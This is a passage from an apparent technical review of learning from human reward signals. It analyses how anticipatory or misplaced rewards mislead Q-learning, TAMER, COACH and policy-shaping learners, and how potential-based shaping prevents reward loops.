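The action-signalling model does not solve the problem of early rewards either, because its formula ties each signal to the action the learner has just taken. Suppose the dog in the two-policy example has taken one praised step along the path, so it gives "keep to the path" a probability of .9. Next it steps into the garden. As it turns back towards the path, its owner says "good dog" to encourage the turn. The dog correctly treats the praise as a message but links it to the step into the garden, so the probability falls back to .5.

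The link between messages and early rewards is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one. A reward meant as an incentive loses much of its effect if the learner receives it before acting, but one meant as a message can come first if the learner can work out what it refers to. Teachers who expect the learner to do this might not worry whether a reward comes just before or just after an action.

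Ho and colleagues come closest to making this connection in *Social is special*, which offers a theory of learning from reward and punishment but no new experiments. In their account, praise and blame give the learner the value of an action, which a Q-learner would have to work out from rewards. They describe a toddler who climbs onto a chair to reach a shiny object on the kitchen counter. The object is a butcher's knife, and his mother punishes him for climbing onto the chair. If he takes the punishment as information about value, he can work out that climbing onto the counter and playing with the shiny object are also bad, because they are the next steps in the same plan.

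The mother punishes an action that has already happened, but mostly because of what would come next. A Q-learner would respond by lowering the value of climbing onto the chair, which is correct here. A signal can therefore be feedback on a past action even when the reason for it lies in the future.

Another of their examples is closer to an anticipatory reward. A toddler called Maria is struggling to open a box, and her mother smiles and encourages her before leaving the room. Maria keeps trying and eventually succeeds. Her mother was approving of what Maria had done so far and urging her to continue, so the smile was partly feedback and partly guidance. A person training a robot could easily press the reward button for both reasons at once.

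### Only a reward button

The third explanation is that teachers often know exactly what the learner should do next, but most reward interfaces give them no way to say it. They may therefore use reward, the only signal they have, to give the instruction. Many players of Sophie's Kitchen, who were in this position, said they had meant their clicks as directions.

If this is the main reason, teachers should give early rewards most often when they want a particular action that the learner is not taking. They should give far fewer once they have a separate channel for instructions. The learner's visible intentions would matter less than under the first explanation, because the teacher would be asking for an action whether or not the learner seemed to have chosen it.

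The experiments by Ho and colleagues can't test this, because their participants also had no way to give instructions. The early speech that Kim and colleagues recorded isn't a clear test either, because people who can speak freely may give advice in words and keep praise for what the robot has done.

This explanation is compatible with the idea that reward is a message. A player who clicks on the bowl to mean "take this" is sending a message and also lacks a better way to send it. The two explanations differ in what would happen if the player had another way.

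### Observations that would separate the explanations

No published study appears to have tested the three explanations side by side. The predictions below follow from the arguments above, though a teacher might act for more than one reason.

| Change to the training | If teachers react to intentions | If reward is a message | If reward is the only tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner gives no sign of its next action | Early rewards become rare | Early rewards continue | Early rewards continue |
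| The learner visibly turns towards the wrong object, and teachers can attach a reward to any object | Punishment for the object it is approaching | Either response | Reward for the object it should use |
| Teachers get a separate way to give instructions | Early approval and disapproval stay in the reward channel | Instructions move, but encouragement may stay | Early rewards mostly disappear |

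The middle column makes the least specific predictions, because the idea that reward is a message explains what a signal means but not much about when people send it. A more direct test would lead some teachers to believe that the robot works out what they mean, and others to believe that it only adds up points for its last action. If teachers send early rewards because they rely on the robot's understanding, the second group should send fewer. Ho and colleagues found much the same pattern of rewards for dogs and children, which suggests that such beliefs may be hard to change.

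The dog task would need only small changes for such a test. Before each step, the dog turned to face the tile it was about to enter, so participants could see where it was going, but in the original experiments they had to wait until it arrived before responding. A new version could let them respond at any time, show the turn to only half of them, and give half of each group a way to point at the next tile.

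The most informative moments would be those when the last step and the next one deserve opposite responses, as when the dog has just entered the garden and is turning back to the path. Praise then would be for the next step, while a scolding would probably be a late response to the last one.

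## What does an anticipatory reward do to a standard reward learner?

A Q-learner credits an early reward to the action it has just taken, so the damage depends on what that action was, how often the teacher repeats the reward, and whether the learner has any other source of reward. Sophie's Kitchen is simple enough to work these effects out by hand. The examples below use Thomaz's settings (α = .3, γ = .75) and start with all Q-values at 0. Thomaz also gave Sophie a penalty of .04 for every step that did not reach the goal, to encourage short sequences, but the examples ignore it except where it changes the result.

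### A single early reward

Everything is still on the shelf. Sophie, facing the table with empty hands, turns to the shelf, and the teacher sends +1, meaning "pick up the bowl". The learner computes:

Q[facing the table, turn to the shelf] ← 0 + .3 × (1 + .75 × 0 − 0) = .3

An anticipatory reward leaves the value of picking up the bowl at 0. At the shelf, Sophie can turn left, turn right or pick up any of the five objects. All seven actions have a value of 0, so Sophie has a one in seven chance of picking up the bowl, the same as if the teacher had done nothing. If Sophie picks it up anyway and the teacher, having already sent a reward, doesn't send another, the value is still 0, and the learner has no record that the teacher wanted the bowl picked up.

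This reward did little harm because there was nothing to do at the table, so turning to the shelf was a useful move. Sophie correctly learned to value the turn, but learned nothing about the bowl.

An early reward does more harm when it follows an action that achieved nothing. Suppose Sophie picks up the spoon, which it will not need until much later, and puts it straight back. The teacher sends +1, meaning "now the bowl", and the value of putting the spoon back rises to .3. The next time Sophie picks up the spoon, the update includes that .3, and the value of picking it up rises to .3 × .75 × .3, or about .07. The bowl is still at 0, so the spoon now has the highest value of any object on the shelf, even though the teacher wanted the bowl. Every new round begins in this same state, so the mistake carries over. The step cost would reduce the effect, because the first pick-up would leave the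 spoon's value slightly below zero and Sophie would tend to try the other objects first.

The action before an anticipatory reward can also be a disaster. Sophie puts the eggs in the oven, receives the built-in penalty of −1, and the kitchen resets. During the pause, the teacher sends +1 to suggest starting with the bowl this time. If the program adds the reward to the penalty, they cancel out, and the value of putting the eggs in the oven stays at 0 when it should have dropped to −.3. If the teacher's reward replaces the penalty, the value rises to .3.

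### A warning that arrives early

Negative rewards can be early too. When Sophie turns to the oven holding the eggs, the teacher sends −1, meaning "don't put them in there". The value of turning to the oven with the eggs falls to −.3, but the value of putting them in stays at 0. Sophie now has three options (turn left, turn right or put the eggs down), so there is still a one in three chance that she puts them in the oven. In later rounds, she is less likely to take the eggs to the oven at all, just as the toddler whose mother punishes him for climbing onto the chair learns not to climb it.

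The same kind of warning does harm after a correct action. Suppose Sophie correctly picks up the tray of batter, and the teacher sends −1 because Sophie might carry it back to the shelf. The value of picking up the tray falls to −.3, while every untried action in that state is still at 0. A learner that always takes the highest-valued action will now try those other actions before it picks up the tray again.

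The step cost does not fix this. A learner that wanders forever and loses .04 per step gets a discounted total of −.04 / (1 − .75), or −.16, so the values of the other actions never fall as low as −.3 unless those actions lead to further punishment. Sophie would pick up the tray only by random choice, or after changing something else in the kitchen, such as where the spoon is, to reach a state where picking up the tray still has its initial value of 0.

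Misplaced praise is easier to correct, because the learner repeats the praised action and, once the teacher stops rewarding it, can find out that it brings nothing. In the example of turning to the shelf, each unrewarded repetition would cut the action's value by 30 per cent, from .3 to .21 to about .15, as long as nothing at the shelf had gained value in the meantime.

### When every arrival earns a reward

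A teacher who wants Sophie to pick up the bowl has a reason to send +1 whenever Sophie faces the shelf, however it got there. The signal depends on where Sophie is and what should happen next, so the learner experiences it as a payment for arriving. Suppose Sophie turns to the table and back again, over and over, and receives +1 on every return:

| After lap | Turn away from the shelf | Turn back to the shelf | Pick up the bowl |
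|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | .30 | 0 |
| 2 | .07 | .53 | 0 |
| 3 | .17 | .70 | 0 |
| very many | 1.71 | 2.29 | 0 |

From the second lap on, turning away has the highest value at the shelf, so a learner that always takes the highest-valued action never tries the bowl. The final values come from a short equation. If V is the value of the loop at the shelf, turning away brings 0, turning back brings 1 a step later, and Sophie is then at the shelf again:

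V = 0 + .75 × 1 + .75² × V, so V = .75 / .4375 ≈ 1.71

Whether a better-informed learner would still choose the loop depends on what else it could earn. If leaving the loop brings one more reward of 1 and then nothing, the loop is worth more, 1.71 against 1. If leaving brings two such rewards in a row, they are worth 1 + .75 = 1.75, slightly more than the loop. When Sophie is at the table or the oven, the next arrival at the shelf is only one turn away, because the three places form a ring. The loop is then worth 2.29, which is more than two further rewards but less than three (2.31). A reward at every step forever would be worth 4, so a teacher who rewards the whole route steadily can make it worth more than the loop until the last few steps.

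These comparisons assume that the teacher never notices the loop or tires of it, that every reward is the same size and that Sophie's actions always work. They also assume that the alternative ends the rewards. If Sophie could pick up the bowl for +1 and then go back to turning for more, it would loop with the bowl in its hands. Including the step cost changes the three figures at the shelf from 1.71, 1 and 1.75 to about 1.55, 0.96 and 1.68, but their order stays the same.

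The discount factor matters much more. At .9, the loop at the shelf is worth 4.74, more than up to six further rewards in a row. At .99, it is worth more than up to 68. Thomaz set the factor to .75, which gave later rewards fairly little weight in Sophie's learning and so limited the value of loops. TAMER does not add up future rewards at all, so it has no incentive to loop, although it can still credit a reward to the wrong action.

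Reinforcement learning researchers already knew this failure from rewards written by engineers. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) recounts the best-known case, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist in 1998 with extra rewards for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in a loop and collect those rewards forever. The paper also reproduces the problem on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. A learner that received an extra reward for every step right or down got worse with practice because it discovered that it could go back and earn the reward again.

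An engineer can rewrite a faulty rule after seeing the loop. Teachers may not do the equivalent, as Ho's experiments with virtual dogs suggested.

### Eligibility traces

Many reward learners credit a reward to several earlier actions. They do this with an *eligibility trace*, a number for each state and action that records how recently the learner took that action in that state. The trace jumps to 1 when the learner takes the action and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every later step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When the learner computes an error, it corrects every Q-value in proportion to its trace.

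Harutyunyan and colleagues used traces in another experiment, with λ = .9 and Sarsa, which is like Q-learning but updates from the value of the action it takes next instead of the highest value available. At Sophie's discount factor, traces would be multiplied by .75 × .9 = .675 at each step. If the teacher sends +1 as Sophie turns to the shelf, turning receives .3, the action before it about .20, and the one before that about .14, while picking up the bowl still receives 0.

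Traces therefore help with late rewards but not with early ones. They can even make matters worse, because a misdirected reward now changes several Q-values. In the shelf example, the first lap would give turning back a value of .3 and turning away .20, so turning away would have the highest value at the shelf after one lap instead of two. Traces change how fast the learner finds the loop, but the loop earns the same reward and so has the same final value. Cobot's algorithm would also have spread an early reward back over previous actions.

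Traces also help when the teacher mixes guidance with ordinary feedback. If the teacher praises Sophie after it picks up the bowl, the turn that led to the pickup immediately gets some of the credit.

### Charging the learner for leaving

A teacher could stop the loop by punishing Sophie for turning away. If each return earns a reward of 1 and each departure earns a punishment greater than .75, each loop gives a net loss. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) turned this idea into a general method. It traced well-known faults in reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning, to rewards that lack this balance.

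In *potential-based shaping*, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to each state according to how promising it is. The learner then receives an extra reward F each time it moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that facing the shelf with empty hands has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0. Turning to the shelf gives a reward of .75 × 1 − 0 = .75. Leaving that state, whether by turning away or by picking up the bowl, gives a reward of −1. Each lap starting at the shelf is worth −1 + .75 × .75 = −.4375, and endless laps add up to −1 after discounting. Picking up the bowl and never returning to that state also gives −1, so the loop has no advantage over it.

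This works for any route because the terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every route from the same starting state gets the same total extra reward. In each state s, the best achievable Q-value of every action falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Individual steps in a loop can still bring positive extra rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but no policy can raise its total extra reward by looping. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form of extra reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

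The cancellation leaves one term at the end of a round, γᵀΦ(s_T), where T is the number of steps in the round and s_T is its end state. If an end state had a high potential, the learner could gain by ending there, even if that state were a disaster. Designers therefore normally set the potential of every end state to 0.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner that starts with the potentials as its Q-values makes the same updates as one that starts at 0 and receives the shaping rewards. Under many common ways of choosing actions, the two also behave identically. Potentials therefore act as initial estimates that the learner's later experience can override. By contrast, a teacher who rewards every arrival at the shelf changes what the learner is trying to achieve.

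### Advice about an action

A potential for states can make the shelf attractive but cannot single out the bowl. For that, the potential has to depend on the action too. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced this version, *look-ahead advice*, in 2003. The extra reward now compares the next action, a′, with the current one:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

If the teacher wants Sophie to pick up the bowl, picking up the bowl at the shelf gets a potential of 1, and everything else stays at 0. The formula seems to do the opposite of what the teacher wants, as Harutyunyan and colleagues note, because the extra reward for picking up the bowl is .75 × 0 − 1 = −1. The learner avoids the problem by adding the potential back when it chooses an action:

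choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

At the shelf, the bowl now scores 0 + 1 = 1 and the other six options score 0, so Sophie picks up the bowl at the first opportunity. The update then lowers the Q-value to −.3, which makes the score .7. The score falls to .49 after a second try and about .34 after a third. The effect of the advice fades if the bowl turns out to be useless, but if the bowl leads to real reward, the score moves towards the true value of picking it up.

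This is very different from the one in seven chance after an ordinary early reward. The advice acts during action selection, before Sophie moves, and its effect on the Q-values wears off with experience. But this only works if the learner has the information that the advice is about the bowl, which a +1 alone doesn't provide.

### Advice that changes over time

Live teachers change their advice as the learner progresses. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials for states can change during training without altering the best policy, provided that each step uses the old potential for the state the learner leaves and the new one for the state it enters:

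F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The potentials must also stay within fixed bounds, and the end states need the same treatment as before.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to let a teacher give any reward as advice. Their learner kept a second set of values, which learned from the negative of the teacher's reward, and used them as changing potentials for actions. Once these values had settled, the extra rewards from the potentials matched the teacher's on average. The researchers claimed that if the potentials started at 0, the learner could ignore the potentials when choosing actions and still find the best policy. On the 20-by-20 grid, this learner reached the goal much sooner than one without advice.

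The claim was wrong. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof. The extra rewards from time t onwards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the current potential, but the original proof used the initial potential. This makes no difference when potentials depend only on the state, because all actions in a state then have the same offset. When potentials also depend on the action, the offsets can differ between actions and change their ranking. Starting the potentials at 0 removes the offset only at the first step.

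Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a two-by-two grid, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method did not settle on the best policy, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential when choosing actions fixed this, but with good advice, the corrected learner learned more slowly than one that received no advice. The potentials kept becoming more negative as the learner received praise, so the correction at selection was more negative than the potentials behind the earlier rewards. As a result, it discouraged the actions the adviser wanted.

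They proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which keeps advice out of the reward. The learner has one set of values for the task and another for the advice. It uses both to choose actions, but gradually reduces the weight of the advice to 0. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues found that PIES reached the best policy with bad advice and learned faster with good advice. But they had to set the speed of the reduction to suit the advice. The best settings were 5 for bad advice and 50 for good, where a higher number means a slower reduction. With a real teacher, the quality of the advice isn't known in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism, that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and end good advice too soon.

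*Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, a demonstration by Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, let people advise a learner while it played and compared it with a copy that had no advice. The demonstration used a new potential-based framework that could handle live feedback, probably the one whose guarantee later failed.

### What the guarantees do not cover

All these methods protect a task that already has its own reward. Many systems with a human teacher have no such reward, because only the teacher's button defines the task. Bahrpeyma separates these cases and limits the potential-based guarantee to extra rewards added to a task reward. If the teacher's signal replaces the task reward, there is no original best policy for the shaping to preserve. PIES would not help either, because the learner's task values would be 0 everywhere once the advice had faded out.

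Sophie falls between these two cases. The kitchen has built-in penalties for disasters and for each step, so an engineer could treat the player's rewards as advice added to these penalties. But the guarantee would apply only to the final policy after enough training. Thomaz's players were trying to teach the robot in a single session, and Bahrpeyma notes that the theorems don't determine whether shaping makes learning faster or slower.

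Live teaching also makes the conditions for changing potentials harder to meet. Teachers react to what the learner has done, so their advice depends on the training history as well as the current state. Bahrpeyma explains that any guarantee then applies to a larger problem that includes this history, and does not automatically carry over to the original task.

None of the methods identifies the action that a reward is about. If the teacher sent +1 as Sophie turned to the shelf, PIES would record it as advice in favour of turning. PIES would keep this mistake from becoming permanent, but Sophie would still miss the request for the bowl.

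### Has anyone measured the harm?

No study published up to October 2026 appears to have isolated the harm that real teachers' anticipatory rewards do to a standard learner. The loops on the grid came from rules that researchers had written. Ho's experiments used real people, but they could only respond after each move. Nearly all of Thomaz's first players taught Sophie the task despite early rewards, but without a comparison group, nobody knows how much those rewards lengthened training. Comparing them with players who also had a guidance channel would not settle this, because the channel would change both the number of early rewards and the amount of useful guidance.

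As a rough calculation, suppose a teacher responds to every action. Most responses are feedback on that action, +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, but a share q are +1 to encourage whatever should come next. A right action then earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 2q − 1. Right actions still earn more unless q is 1, so a learner that compared only immediate rewards would usually learn to choose them, though it would need more data to tell them from wrong ones.

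A Q-learner also adds up future rewards, so a smaller share of early rewards can cause trouble. If q is the share of responses that are an early +1, turning away from the shelf (wrong) and back again (right) forever is worth (2q − .25) / .4375. This is positive when q is above one in eight, and exceeds a single further reward of 1 when q is above about 34 per cent. These thresholds are for a simplified teacher who never misses an action and never changes strategy. Thomaz's data are not enough to tell which side of them real teachers fall on.

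## Do learners built for human feedback cope better?

Algorithms designed for human teachers handle loops and slow reactions better than Q-learning does, but they handle anticipatory rewards no better, because they still credit a reward only to actions the learner has already taken. Three well-known designs, TAMER, COACH and policy shaping, are based on different assumptions about what a person's reward means. The bowl example, in which the teacher sends +1 for "pick up the bowl" just after Sophie has turned to the shelf, shows where the reward ends up in each.

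### TAMER predicts the teacher's reward

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed that the learner should build a model of its teacher. The model, Ĥ(s, a), predicts the reward the teacher will give for action a in state s. After receiving a reward h, the learner moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α(h − Ĥ(s, a))

The learner then takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone calculated predictions from a weighted sum of features so that the learner could handle states it had not encountered. For Sophie, a table with one entry for each state-action pair is enough.

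The update has no term for future rewards. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive teacher considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. With α = .3, the prediction for turning to the shelf rises to .3 and the prediction for the bowl stays at 0, as in the Q-learner.

The two learners differ when the teacher sends +1 on every arrival at the shelf. TAMER's prediction for turning to the shelf climbs towards 1, but turning away has earned no reward of its own, so its prediction stays at 0, the same as for the bowl, and Sophie will try the bowl sooner or later. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call the loops "positive circuits" and trace them to high discount factors combined with people's bias towards positive reward. Knox, Stone and Breazeal point out in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013) that when a learner ignores future rewards, the teacher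 has to show it what is right in every situation, whereas a Q-learner can work backwards from a reward for the finished cake.

TAMER also ignores silence, because a teacher who sends nothing may have stopped paying attention. This makes the effect of misplaced praise last longer. If a Q-learner is wrongly praised for putting the spoon back, the extra value it gives that action gradually fades once the praise stops. A TAMER learner keeps all of the extra value, and puts the spoon back whenever it is in the same state again, until the teacher punishes it. However, TAMER does not spread the praise to picking up the spoon, whereas Q-learning does.

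An early warning can still discourage Sophie from a correct action, such as picking up the tray of batter, until the teacher has punished the alternatives too. Knox and Stone expect teachers to do this, and say a good trainer punishes each unwanted action until another action ranks higher.

### When actions come faster than rewards

One of Knox and Stone's test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain the momentum to climb out. The car takes an action about every 150 milliseconds, so nobody can judge one action before the next begins. TAMER handles this by dividing each reward among recent actions. An action that began t₂ seconds before the reward and ended t₁ seconds before it receives this share:

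credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₁ to x = t₂

Here f(x) is the probability density of the teacher's delay, so the credit is the probability that the teacher meant this action. The credits for all the actions add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated all delays between .2 and .6 seconds as equally likely. For Nexi, the robot in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox and colleagues used .2 to .8 seconds.

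Suppose Sophie works without pauses and each turn takes a second. It turns from the shelf to the table and then back, and the teacher sends +1 for the bowl half a second into the return. With Nexi's window, the two turns split the credit equally, because the return covers delays of .2 to .5 seconds and turning away covers .5 to .8. Both predictions rise to .3 × .5 = .15, and the bowl stays at 0. Turning away now has the highest prediction at the shelf, and turning back has the highest at the table, so Sophie will go back and forth after a single early reward until the teacher objects. TAMER removes the Q-learner's incentive to loop, but its credit window can create another loop when actions are short. The pause after each of Sophie's actions in Thomaz's game would prevent this.

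Knox and Stone's window also gives no credit to anything that began less than .2 seconds before the reward, because people cannot react that fast. But a teacher who expects an action does not need to react to it. If the teacher presses the button just as Sophie reaches for the bowl, the press could easily be in anticipation of the reach. Under this rule, the reach would still get no credit.

Nexi also took a moment to start moving visibly after choosing a new action, so a reward could go to the wrong action even when the trainer did not give it early. Knox and colleagues made turns last 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds to give the trainer time to respond to the visible movement.

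People without programming experience can train these learners. Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and their learners cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone's own attempts with Sarsa reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. But in Tetris, the backward rule can credit a reward to the wrong piece. Each action is the final placement of one piece, and Knox, Glass and colleagues explain in *How humans teach agents* (2012) that any reward sent while a piece is falling counts for the piece before it. If a player sees a piece heading for the right gap and presses the key early, the praise goes to the previous piece.

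An experiment in the same article offers a check on how much this matters. In it, 27 students knew that the Tetris learner was learning from them, while another 30 believed they were critiquing a recording and so had little reason to send hints. If hints had been common and harmful, the second group should have produced better players. Knox and colleagues found little difference in how well the learners played or how often people sent rewards. They suggest that either the feedback hardly differed or the learners tolerated the difference. They were not looking for early rewards, so this is only weak evidence that such rewards did little harm, and it comes from a game that gives people plenty of time to judge each piece.

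### COACH adjusts the policy directly

TAMER assumes that a teacher would give the same reward for the same action whatever the learner usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, contradicts this with the virtual-dog experiment mentioned earlier. In the end, all the dogs took the same detour to the goal, and people rated the first step of the detour on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 for dogs that had previously cut through forbidden tiles, −10.8 for dogs that had previously taken the best route, and −18.3 for dogs that had always taken the detour.

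MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the learner would do on average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the average value of the learner's usual behaviour in s. Their algorithm, COACH, has no reward model and keeps no Q-values. It uses the feedback f to change the policy itself:

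θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, θ is the set of numbers that determine these probabilities, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that raises the probability of a fastest. Positive feedback makes the credited action more likely, and negative feedback less likely.

Sophie can only turn left or right when it is at the table with empty hands. Suppose it keeps a preference for each action, starts with a 50 per cent chance of each and uses a learning rate of .3. The teacher's +1 raises the chance of turning to the shelf to about 57 per cent, but the chance of picking up the bowl at the shelf is still one in seven.

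Repetition makes this worse in COACH than in TAMER. TAMER treats each reward as a target, so after many hints of +1 its prediction for the turn settles near 1. In COACH, every hint makes the turn more likely. MacGlashan and colleagues present this property as a strength, because TAMER could unlearn a behaviour learned from a burst of rewards if the teacher later gave that behaviour only a single reward.

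COACH has some protection against encouragement that has nothing to do with the last action. MacGlashan and colleagues show that it still improves the policy if the feedback differs from Q(s, a) by an amount that depends only on the state, because that amount shifts the feedback for all actions equally and cancels out on average. Suppose the rough teacher from the Q-learning calculation sends +1 purely as encouragement in a share q of responses. This constant part cancels, so the average update points the right way at 1 − q of its normal size. If a third of the responses are encouragement, the learner improves about two-thirds as fast, whereas a Q-learner with the same teacher can collect reward by turning in circles.

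This protection fails in the bowl example, because a teacher who sends +1 only when Sophie arrives at the shelf favours whichever action led there. COACH also spreads credit backwards. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They applied each signal to the action taken six steps (about .2 seconds) earlier, and used eligibility traces to give some credit to the actions before that. For signals of +1 and −1, the credit halved with about every .45 seconds further back in time. For a stronger signal of +4, it halved only about every 3.8 minutes, which was longer than it took to train any of the five behaviours. A teacher who sent +4 as a hint would have reinforced almost everything the robot had done so far.

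The trainer, one of the researchers, found another way to guide the robot. The trainer first taught it to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and sent +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. The ball served as guidance and the button as feedback, just as animal trainers use a lure and a treat. TAMER failed to learn from this method, which depends on rewarding a long sequence at once. But the study had only one trainer, an expert, so it cannot show whether ordinary teachers would separate the two signals as clearly.

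### Policy shaping labels actions as right or wrong

Griffith and colleagues proposed policy shaping in 2013 and tested it with a simulated teacher. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* (2015), tested it with people. The method treats each signal as a vote on whether an action was right in a given state. The probability that an action is right is:

P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

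Δ is the number of positive votes minus the number of negative ones, and C is the probability that any one vote is correct. An action without votes has a probability of .5. The learner also runs ordinary Q-learning on the task's own reward. To select an action, it multiplies each action's probability from the Q-values by its probability from the votes, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

Cederborg and colleagues set C to .7. In the bowl example, the +1 means that turning to the shelf has a .7 probability of being right, compared with .5 for turning the other way. If the Q-values don't yet favour either, Sophie turns to the shelf 58 per cent of the time. The bowl has no votes, so the chance that she chooses it is again one in seven. If the vote had gone to the bowl, that chance would have been 19 per cent instead of 14. Policy shaping uses the vote during action selection, but it counts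 the vote for the wrong action.

Votes do not accumulate along a route, so praising Sophie for turning back to the shelf gives her no reason to turn away first. Repeated hints are still a problem because the formula assumes a teacher's mistakes are independent. Three early votes for the same turn give it a probability of .93, even though all three come from the same habit. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

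Bahrpeyma classifies TAMER as reward replacement, and COACH and policy shaping as "reward-adjacent guidance" because they act on the policy rather than through the task reward. "Guidance" here refers to where the signal acts. In both COACH and policy shaping, the signal is still about something the learner has already done.

### Twenty-six people judge Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues showed 26 volunteers from their campus videos of Pac-Man, a character that eats food in a maze while avoiding a ghost. Pac-Man paused after each move, and the volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers had played the games in advance, so everyone judged the same moves. For comparison, they built a simulated teacher from a policy that always won. It gave positive feedback on moves that matched this policy and negative feedback on others.

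Each set of judgements then went to a learner that played 1,000 games. Winning was worth 500 points, death cost 500, each piece of food added 10 and each step cost 1. The average scores over the 1,000 games were:

| Source of the judgements | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means no mistake | 447 | 371 |
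| People told that silence means Pac-Man could do better | 459 | 410 |

The simulated teacher, which the researchers had expected to do best, did worse than the people because it disapproved of any winning strategy other than its own, whereas people accepted several. The reported margins of error are small, but they come from 780 learning runs based on only 26 people's judgements, so they probably understate how much the results might differ with another group of teachers.

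The experiment also tested how to interpret silence. People gave no judgement about 30 per cent of the time. Counting those gaps as approval improved the learner's scores, even for people who had heard that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. But the moves came from the researchers' own games and were better than random, so approving all of them would have helped anyway. Cederborg and colleagues therefore could not conclude that people mean approval when they say nothing.

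These results support treating feedback as a label on an action when the teacher is judging a past action. They provide little evidence about anticipatory rewards, because a hint could not have changed a recorded game and teachers were told to judge the action just taken.

### Training deep networks in real time

Deep TAMER, introduced in 2018, uses a neural network to predict the teacher's reward, so it can learn directly from screen images. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports that Deep TAMER spread each reward evenly over actions from .2 to 4 seconds earlier. In the paper's own system, also called GUIDE, the teacher moves a mouse pointer up and down a window to give a continuous rating between −1 and 1, which is added to the task's reward at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested the system with 50 people with no training in the tasks, using a bowling game and two maze games,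 Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek.

Each person gave feedback for ten minutes, then a network that had learned to imitate their ratings took over for another ten. In the maze games, the learners' average success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than with an improved version of Deep TAMER. Real-time human ratings can therefore train a deep network, but the imitating network would also have learned and repeated any early ratings.

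GUIDE lacks one of TAMER's protections because it adds up future ratings with a discount factor of .99, a setting that made the loop at Sophie's shelf very rewarding. The maze games happen to avoid this problem because each step subtracts 1 point and the rating adds at most 1, so a loop can never earn a positive total. A task without a step penalty might still have the problem.

To allow for reaction time, Zhang and colleagues shifted every rating back in time by a fixed amount, 2 seconds in the bowling game and 1 second in the maze games. They chose these values by trying the system themselves. They argue that a constant delay is a reasonable assumption when ratings are continuous, although they note that delays vary between people. In Hide-and-Seek, people with faster reflexes tended to train better learners. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those people's ratings matched the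 actions more closely.

A backward shift moves an early reward further from its target. The table shows how each timing rule handles a reward that the teacher sends half a second before the intended action begins.

| System | Where it looks for the action, before the reward | Where an early reward lands, before the intended action |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER, Mountain Car | .2 to .6 seconds | .7 to 1.1 seconds |
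| TAMER, Nexi | .2 to .8 seconds | .7 to 1.3 seconds |
| COACH, TurtleBot | .2 seconds, fading further back | .7 seconds or more |
| Deep TAMER | .2 to 4 seconds | .7 to 4.5 seconds |
| GUIDE, maze games | 1 second | 1.5 seconds |
| GUIDE, bowling | 2 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Of these rules, only the 2012 version of TAMER in which the robot announces its next action can credit a reward to an action that starts after it. A continuous rating reduces the problem, because a teacher who raises the pointer early may keep it raised during the action. Then only the first part of the rating is misplaced.

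In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the ratings from GUIDE's 50 teachers. They found that the same person often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour, which they attributed to teachers changing their standards during training. For example, a teacher may reward wandering around a maze at first and penalise it later. Their method compares behaviour only within windows of ten ratings, or five seconds, assuming that the teacher's standard stays the same within each window. It converts each window into 45 pairwise comparisons, counts differences smaller than 5 per cent of the rating range as ties, and trains a reward model to predict the preferred behaviour in each pair. A second version combines many teachers' reward models by voting.

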